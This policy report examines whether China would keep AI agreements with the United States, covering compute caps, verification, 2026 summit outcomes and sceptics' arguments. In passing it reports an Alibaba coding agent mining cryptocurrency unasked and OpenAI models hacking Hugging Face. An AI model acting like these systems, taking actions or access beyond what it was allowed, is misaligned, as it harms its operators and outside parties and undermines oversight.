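# Can China Be Trusted to Keep AI Commitments? The Arguments, the Record and the Verification Problem

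## What does it mean to trust a country with an AI commitment?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and an international limit on the technology would achieve little unless it held in both countries. Whether China would keep to such a limit became an open dispute in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress on the most capable systems and an attempt at global coordination. In an interview *Fortune* published the same day, Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, thought a US-China deal could fit on one page, as Ma reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (2026). The deal would set rules on development and testing that everyone must meet before proceeding, with oversight by the two countries or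 an international body. Seventeen Democratic senators later urged President Trump to seek common testing rules from President Xi Jinping and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, had gone further before the two presidents met in May. He wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to abide by it.

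These objections differ, because Bessent predicted that China would refuse to stop, while McGuire predicted that it would break any promise to do so. A refusal would not harm the United States if American restraint depended on Chinese restraint, but a broken promise could leave the United States paused while China moved ahead. Both governments were refusing that month. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American alarm "fear-mongering" and Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

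### What an agreement would limit

Most proposals cover frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A frontier model from 2024 is ordinary in 2026, so a treaty that restricts "frontier models" restricts something different every year unless it also states a fixed measure.

The usual proposal is to measure compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train a model or to run it afterwards. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Compute is easier to measure than a model's abilities because chips sit in buildings and draw electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International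 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs.

Compute is also China's scarcest AI resource. One estimate, in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), puts China's access to computing power at one-seventh of America's. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as US firms. The first figure measures access and the second measures production. Foreign chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent through the cloud presumably explain much of the gap. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in order to keep its supply of compute small. Beijing has often asked Washington to loosen them as a condition for any talks about AI.

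A developer short of compute can save some of it by distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of systematically distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the method as standard industry practice, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Distillation is a problem for any treaty that counts only compute, because a lab could make its model more capable without a training run large enough to exceed the limit.

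Leading American companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access to them, while Chinese companies have favoured open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a later promise to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model would be worth very little. But outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its maker, which they cannot do with a model that never leaves the company.

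### Four questions in one word

Someone who says China can or cannot be trusted with an AI agreement may be answering any of four questions, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

Whether Beijing means what it says is a question about its intention when it makes a promise. McGuire thinks the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to get technology. But *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, though the article did not call for slowing down. Both readings could be right, since a government can sincerely fear runaway AI and still use safety talks to ask for chips.

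Beijing may be sincere about a commitment and still fail to make its companies comply. It may lack officials who understand the models, or local authorities and firms may have strong reasons to ignore violations. *Local detours on a narrow path* tests a proposed AI treaty against these incentives in China's political economy. Companies also do not fully control their own systems. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents, a program that carries out software tasks by itself, had mined cryptocurrency without being asked to. Complying with a ban on some kinds of AI behaviour would therefore require engineering skill as well as managers' willingness to obey.

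Trust depends partly on whether China's interests would keep it compliant after circumstances change. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If Beijing held its developers back while believing that American labs were secretly advancing, he writes, it would have every reason to defect. The Center for American Progress sees one interest that might last, which is preventing an AI system from causing nationwide chaos that would threaten the Party's hold on power. But interests in this field can shift within months. An adviser to the Chinese government, quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, said that Beijing may no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese labs had released a run of impressive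 models since April.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* says others could not tell if China cheated, because AI research that honours a treaty looks the same as research that violates it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes that technical obstacles to monitoring make a slowdown unworkable. Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible, but that an agreement needs only to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the terms becomes the better choice.

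A good answer to one question can partly make up for a poor answer to another. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check the other's command system, but this seems tolerable because it is hard to see what either would gain by handing that decision to a machine. A cap on training is a much harder case because secretly exceeding it might bring a real advantage, so each side must be able to detect violations by the other. Company compliance is harder to make up for, because a government's good faith does not help if its ministries cannot see what a laboratory is doing.

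All four questions also apply to Washington. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV raised the question about control, demanding that the United States first prove that any rules would be equally effective against its own companies.

### Trust, reliability, verification

A commitment is any stated promise about future conduct, from a loose declaration to a binding treaty clause. Suppose, for example, China promises that no developer on its territory will start a training run above a fixed amount of compute without notifying the United States a month in advance.

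Trust means relying on another party's promise without being able to check it fully. Suppose China promised to notify the United States of every training run above a set threshold. The United States would be trusting China if it held back its own training because of those notices while it could observe only some Chinese data centres. Reliability is how often a party does what it promised, judged from its record and its incentives. If China reported eleven of twelve such runs in a year, its record would be good. But if cheating offered little gain that year, the record would be a poor guide to how China would act when cheating offered a lot.

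Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, for instance by comparing the notices of large training runs with the electricity that large data centres draw. Compliance means acting in line with the text of a commitment, which can still defeat its purpose. For example, a laboratory complies if it splits one large run into two that each fall just below the reporting threshold.

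A costly signal is an action that a party planning to cheat would not take because it would lose too much. Admitting permanent foreign inspectors to the largest data centres would be one, because it would ruin a government's plan to cheat but take only some privacy from an honest government.

Verification reduces the amount of trust an agreement needs, though probably never to zero. That is why several people who favour talks do not argue that China is trustworthy. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) says success would mean that each side could see enough of what the other fears, and is doing about those fears, that neither could still use suspicion as an excuse for reckless speed. It would not mean trusting Beijing.

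### Why precision matters

In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded with 28 other countries in July 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. It is hard to name an action that would clearly break this promise, since a government could approve almost any model and maintain that people were still in charge of it. Chinese writers also use "loss of control" in many different senses, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites. Such a vague promise is easy to keep, so observers would learn almost nothing from seeing China keep it.

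A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let an observer start out thinking it equally likely that a government would honour a costly limit and that it would cheat. After the government does something, the odds change by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an honest government would do it ÷ chance that a cheating government would do it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest government would endorse human control 95 times in 100 and a cheating one 90 times in 100. An observer who was 50 percent confident that the government was honest would be about 51 percent confident after the endorsement. If the government also admitted inspectors, which an honest one might do 60 times in 100 and a cheating one only 10, the observer's confidence would rise to about 86 percent. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is close to one for a vague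 promise, however solemnly a leader makes it.

The same rule applies to promises a government has already kept. Sending a notice before every large training run would be evidence of a government's honesty only if it stood to gain from hiding some runs and outsiders had a fair chance of finding them. With nothing to gain, a dishonest government would report every run too, and without a fair chance of detection, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

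Altman's one-page agreement would face this difficulty. One page could set out the principle that neither country should take more than a certain level of risk, but could hardly include a method of measuring risk. Wagman proposes that the parties agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige them to slow down. Some of these, such as an unusual jump in compute use, could be defined numerically. Others, such as a development practice that makes it harder for humans to see what an AI system is doing, would need a lot of drafting before two hostile governments interpreted them the same way.

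Precise commitments have their own drawbacks. Negotiators can most easily be precise about what they can count, which may be only loosely related to the danger. Naval treaties between the world wars could limit ships by tonnage, but R Street points out that AI has no equivalent, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do. Compute is probably the closest substitute available, though it has the weakness that distillation exposes. Governments also sign fewer precise promises, because rivals can catch them breaking those.

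Talks can go ahead without any such promise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating a dialogue about reducing risk as a negotiation over binding limits. The two governments have since set up a dialogue about reducing risk. By November it covered exchanges on how to test models and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Such exchanges require little trust, and they also provide little evidence about whether China would keep a promise that harmed its interests.

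### Who would have to keep the promise

"Beijing" is shorthand for a Party leadership and a crowd of agencies with overlapping duties. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and that in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack the authority to act on the results. These are the main Chinese institutions:

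- The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping decides policy above the level of the ministries, often through "leading groups" that draw several agencies together. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks that China might be ready to set one up for AI.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, polices online content and registers chatbots and similar services for the public.
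- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and also oversees technical standards for it.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research academy. It tests AI products and helps to draft standards.
- The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to CAICT, has collected companies' signatures on voluntary safety commitments.
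- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of research institutions that speaks for Chinese AI safety work abroad. It has no power to give a company orders.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, builds models of its own and studies the risks of advanced ones.

The conduct that a treaty would restrict takes place mostly inside companies:

- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, makes low-cost open-weight models. One of its engineers, Shengyu Liu, wrote in September that frontier AI should be open and inexpensive for everyone, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be relied on to make it so, Forlini reported.
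- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. After it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. It wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.
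- MiniMax, based in Shanghai, sells language and video models and runs consumer apps built on them.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Its chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, "a very plain idea".

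## What has the Chinese government promised on AI?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has joined or issued several statements about AI, but none sets a limit that an inspector could measure. The US and Chinese governments published a few of these promises in nearly the same words. Others appear only in Chinese documents, and the only evidence for one is what an American official said on television. These differences matter for judging China's reliability, because showing that it broke a promise requires first establishing what it promised.

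### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first in a series of summits on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Britain published it as a single text, so China and the United States made the same promise.

The declaration recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but its commitments are weakly worded. Governments "resolve" to work together, and they "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A government could take no action on its own laboratories without breaching these commitments. Almost the only part an outsider could check was the plan to meet again in 2024.

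China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed a separate set of corporate pledges. In February 2025 China signed the much more general statement of the Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

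Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement or project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two governments' own summaries of the meeting. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

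Brookings says the talks drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That is probably too simple. The North America and Oceania department of China's foreign ministry led the delegation, but the science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry also took part, according to Geopolitechs. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation.

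Geopolitechs seems to have a better explanation, which is that the governments wanted different things from the meeting. Beijing treated AI talks as one more way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese delegation would still have complained about chips even if it had included more engineers.

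Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The only earlier official channel on AI therefore lapsed because of American politics, so its end is not evidence that China abandons talks.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The quoted words are from the White House's announcement, and the same point appears in China's summary of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had each already given a similar assurance, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

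Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Brookings points out that it was not a formal agreement. Neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each government already favoured. As far as anyone knows, China has kept to the statement, but if this account is right, it gave up nothing to do so.

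The statement is specific enough that a government would plainly break it by letting a machine decide to launch. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI system detected an attack, chose the targets and gave an officer two minutes to confirm the strike, a human would still formally be making the decision, and both governments would be in compliance.

### Beijing's own plan

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published its own 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls on all parties to assess the risks of AI systems, manage each system according to its risk, develop ways to test the systems and share information about threats.

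Several of the plan's recommendations would be useful in a treaty, since governments that test models in the same way can at least discuss the same results. But Washington never endorsed the plan, and the plan gives no government a specific task or deadline. China could hardly breach it except by failing to follow its own recommendations at home.

The plan followed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Under that initiative, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi used nearly the same words at the White House in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the September version closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier, and suggested that Xi was borrowing the UN's language. But the phrase had been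 in Beijing's own documents since 2023, so it looks like a settled Chinese position and is unlikely to be a concession that Trump or anyone else won.

### The three meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the official American list of results, was released two days before Guo spoke. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

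American officials confirmed this only in interviews, which Geopolitechs collected. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo had described the task much more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Both governments promised to talk, but the promise had no date or agenda, so they would have broken it only by never meeting.

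China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry said it took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those consultations, met in New York that week.

The setting matters because both governments bring lists of demands to a trade negotiation, and Roytburg reported that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week. Brookings had advised keeping talks about AI risk separate from export controls and staffing them with technical specialists.

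The September summit produced the closest thing to a shared text since Lima, although each government published its own list of results. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two items in almost the same words. The Chinese version puts the next exchange "in" November 2026 and the American one "by" November.

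According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. None of China's eight items mentions this, and the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. If Xi did agree to the new name, China's own announcement of the summit broke that agreement, though nobody would call that cheating. Even on something as trivial as a name, one government can easily announce a promise that the other does not think it has made.

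China did much the same in the other direction. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and had pointed out that the two countries should use their respective strengths and not guard against each other, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither point is among the eight items that his own ministry published. If Beijing later accused Washington of violating this understanding by restricting chip sales, American officials could fairly reply that they had never endorsed it.

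### The incident channel so far

A channel for AI incidents could be valuable even between governments that distrust each other. An AI system that malfunctions and breaks into foreign computers can look like a deliberate attack, and a quick message might stop the victim from retaliating. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington was behind it.

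The September text would not have obliged Washington to explain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent had described the American proposal as a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security. That suggests a duty to report, but the published text has only a "communication channel". Either government can leave the channel unused without breaking its promise, so the only clear breach so far would be never setting it up.

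An existing communication line may also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. At the September summit, the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Amodei had proposed a different order to the UN Security Council that same week. Roytburg reports that he wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then add a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which is understandable because a warning line doesn't require either side to admit inspectors or give up a capability.

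Analysts considered the result modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts there thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

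It is unclear what would count as holding the November exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month. On that reading, the two leaders could have kept the promise by exchanging a few sentences about AI.

### Bessent's agreement on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua reports no agreement on AI and does not mention its military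 use.

The next day, in a CNBC interview, Bessent listed an agreement on military AI among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview at length. Neither government included the agreement in a written statement.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he narrowed this to say that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

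These rules would forbid very different things. If a commander orders an attack by a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the last version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first version forbids it because the drones make military decisions with no human involved. The first version would also forbid some existing American weapons, such as the Phalanx gun on warships, which has a mode that detects incoming missiles and fires at them without a sailor's approval. It is hard to believe that Trump agreed to switch off that mode, so Bessent more likely meant the narrow reading, if the presidents settled on any wording at all.

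China has used narrow definitions in this area before. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which would have to meet five conditions, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. Almost any weapon a military would want can be shut off, so the ban would cover almost none. A Chinese official could therefore sincerely endorse human involvement in military decisions while meaning only to rule out weapons that meet all five conditions.

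Several things could explain Beijing's silence about the agreement. Xi may have agreed in conversation and seen no need to publish it. He may have repeated his usual line about human control, which Bessent then took to cover weapons. Or Beijing may have agreed but kept the promise out of its readout so that nobody could hold China to it. A sceptic would choose the last explanation, but the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

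*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. If a Chinese drone killed someone without a human order, Washington might call it a broken promise and Beijing might deny ever having made one, so an outsider would learn almost nothing about China's reliability. Trump and Xi could clear this up by publishing one agreed sentence when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

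### The United Nations and the military AI summits

China would rather make AI rules at the United Nations than in small groups led by the United States. Geopolitechs describes a Chinese framework that gives the UN the central role and bases rules on broad consensus, while the United States has avoided endorsing a UN-centred system.

In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution in the UN General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither is binding, and neither restricts what a developer may train. Enforcing a binding UN system would also be difficult, because the Security Council is the UN body that can order sanctions, and China and the United States can each veto its decisions.

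On military AI the main forum outside the UN has been REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began. China's position has changed from one to the next:

- In The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and about 60 other countries in a "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI. It set no specific rules.
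- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a representative but did not endorse it.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration. China and the United States both declined.

China has also not joined the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. All of these texts are voluntary, so China could have signed them for the praise and then ignored them. Instead, it declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, as it had declined to sign the ministers' statement on AI risk in the same city four months earlier. These refusals are some evidence that Chinese officials take the wording of even non-binding documents seriously.

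The evidence is weak, though, because Beijing may simply dislike forums run by American allies, whatever the document contains. A government that avoids precise promises is also a frustrating partner, though in a different way than one that breaks them. By 2026 the United States had become no easier to persuade to sign, which may matter just as much for a treaty between the two countries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

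China's most ambitious step has been to found its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and it launched a year later. Roytburg reports that its 29 members include Pakistan but no major Western democracy.

Beijing set out three aims when it proposed WAICO: cooperation on AI innovation, wider access to the technology for developing countries, and coordination on governance. The aims did not include inspecting laboratories or data centres. Roytburg similarly says the organisation appeals to developing countries as a way to share in AI without depending on a few American companies.

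Members who join for that reason have little reason to demand inspections of the country that supplies them. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister called for humans to keep judgment and control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of American chip controls.

WAICO could still become useful for some purposes, such as common testing standards that Chinese companies would have to meet to sell to member countries. But it cannot reassure Washington about China's conduct while the United States is not a member, because any evidence it gathered would go to other governments. Brookings would keep WAICO separate from the bilateral talks in any case.

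### How other countries judge China

In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share across countries was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

China came last, but ten of the 25 countries surveyed are European, which probably helps the EU, and Pakistan was not included. The question was also about regulating AI well, which is different from keeping an international agreement. A person might think Chinese rules oppressive and still expect Beijing to honour a treaty that suited it. The poll does show that the United States, with a little over a third, cannot credibly present itself to the world as the trusted party in a deal with China.

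The figures for both countries are low, so someone else could write the rules. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China and the United States both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block it.

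Beijing should find human oversight easy to accept, because Xi has been saying similar things since 2023. Incident disclosure would build on the September channel, but might require governments to report incidents. Independent checks would be new. None of the AI statements China has joined so far gives outsiders the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

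## Why do sceptics say Beijing would break an AI agreement?

China's promises on AI have been so loose that sceptics can point to few broken ones. Most of their case is therefore a prediction about how China would behave under a stricter agreement, which nobody has written yet. They base that prediction on China's position in the AI race, its political system, its behaviour in talks, its fears and its military doctrine. These arguments are easy to confuse, and some of them contradict each other.

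### A country that is behind could gain by cheating

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat" and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. McGuire, more cautiously, thinks an effective agreement is out of reach as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating.

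Both versions assume that China is behind, that a limit would hold back an honest leader more than a dishonest follower, and that the follower would probably get away with cheating. The strength of the motive depends on how far behind China is, and that gap is very different for models and for chips.

In May 2026, McGuire estimated that Chinese models were eight months behind American ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the test scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with those of the best closed models on public sale, and put the gap at about three months on 3 December. These estimates measure different things, so they don't prove that China has gained five months since May, and American labs also have stronger models that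 they have not released. But the Chinese writer Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, also concluded that the gap keeps narrowing, noting that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking.

China is much further behind in chips, with perhaps a seventh of America's access to computing power and a far smaller share of production. Zhou reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the hard limit on AI's growth, which would make the chip gap matter less if it were true in China. But McGuire says Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly named the export controls as their biggest constraint.

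A country is more tempted to cheat when its models are only slightly behind. If Chinese models are three months behind, one large secret training run might put them ahead, whereas a country two years behind would probably need several.

The chip gap, however, gives China a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power and China has 10, and each can put half of its total into its largest training run. Without a treaty, the largest runs are 35 units and 5. A treaty that caps every run at 2 units would make the two countries' largest runs equal. China could secretly train a model with 5 units, but that would divert half its chips from other work. If the Americans found out and abandoned the treaty, China would again face runs seven times the size of its own.

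In this example, the country with fewer chips benefits more from the cap and loses more if it collapses. A character in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, similarly argues that China has more reason than the United States to want a pause because it is losing the race. The character is defending a mutual pause in which each country monitors the other's data centres, and complains that opponents keep attacking a unilateral American pause instead. The cap example leaves out distillation and better algorithms, either of which could let a country with few chips gain a lot by cheating.

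Beijing's conduct in 2026 fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's argument. If the Chinese government wanted to trap the United States in a treaty and then ignore it, Amodei's call in September for a slowdown gave it a good opportunity. It could have endorsed the idea loudly at little risk, because Trump opposed it. Instead, it rejected the idea, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. It may have suspected a trap itself, because Amodei had also warned about Chinese dominance, and Chinese state media denounced a "Cold War playbook", according to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*. Still, a government that planned to sign and cheat would probably have shown more interest in signing.

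R Street supports the motive argument with the examples of Japan and the Soviet Union. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage and seemed to work for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other navies had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

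The cases are less alike than R Street suggests. Japan left openly, with two years' notice. An open exit from an AI treaty would start a race in which the side with seven times the computing power had the advantage. The Soviet case is closer to what sceptics fear, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the case shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance.

### Treaties bind Washington but not the Party

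Dodge and Hochberg also argue that, because of China's system of government, a treaty would restrain only one side. By their account, the law generally backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so companies there would more or less obey, while in China politics comes before law and the Party would make sure that developers did not obey. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's evasion of nuclear agreements as precedents.

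The argument that an agreement would legally bind American labs but not Chinese ones holds only if Congress writes the limit into law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A one-page understanding between two presidents, of the kind Altman has in mind, would have even less legal force.

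Germany is a poor example too, because its secret rearmament began in the 1920s under the Weimar Republic, which had elections, a parliament and working courts. The army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' sight. The rule of law did not make Germany keep the treaty, and in 1931 a German court convicted the magazine editor Carl von Ossietzky of treason after his magazine exposed some of the secret air programme.

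A better version of the argument would be about secrecy. An American laboratory that broke a cap would have to worry about employees talking to reporters, rivals suing and Congress holding hearings. An engineer who exposed a secret project in China would risk prison, and no opposition party would take up the case. Sean Durns makes a related point in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*. He says that from about 2010 China broke up much of the American spy network in the country, which left Washington badly placed to catch violations.

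Durns also lists subjects on which he says Beijing has lied, including COVID-19, its spy balloons, its carbon emissions and the size of its arsenal. Hiding emissions could breach a reporting duty, but lying about a balloon doesn't break any promise. The list is a reason not to take Beijing's word that it is complying with an agreement, but few supporters of an agreement propose relying on Beijing's word.

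He also concedes that American politicians who had backed arms agreements with Moscow were often reluctant to admit that the agreements were failing. Inspections that found a Chinese violation would achieve little if the president who had signed the treaty preferred not to announce it.

### Beijing comes to safety talks for chips

McGuire argues that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. He cites the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where Chinese officials complained about export controls. He thinks Beijing is not very willing to make and keep serious commitments.

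Wanting chips is a plausible motive, but it does not show that Beijing would break a promise. Governments often ask for something in return for a concession, and if China got chips for accepting a limit and would lose them for breaking it, it would have a reason to comply. The main danger is that Beijing might get the chips first and then let the talks stall. Washington could guard against that by releasing chips in stages or, as McGuire recommends, by refusing to discuss chips at all.

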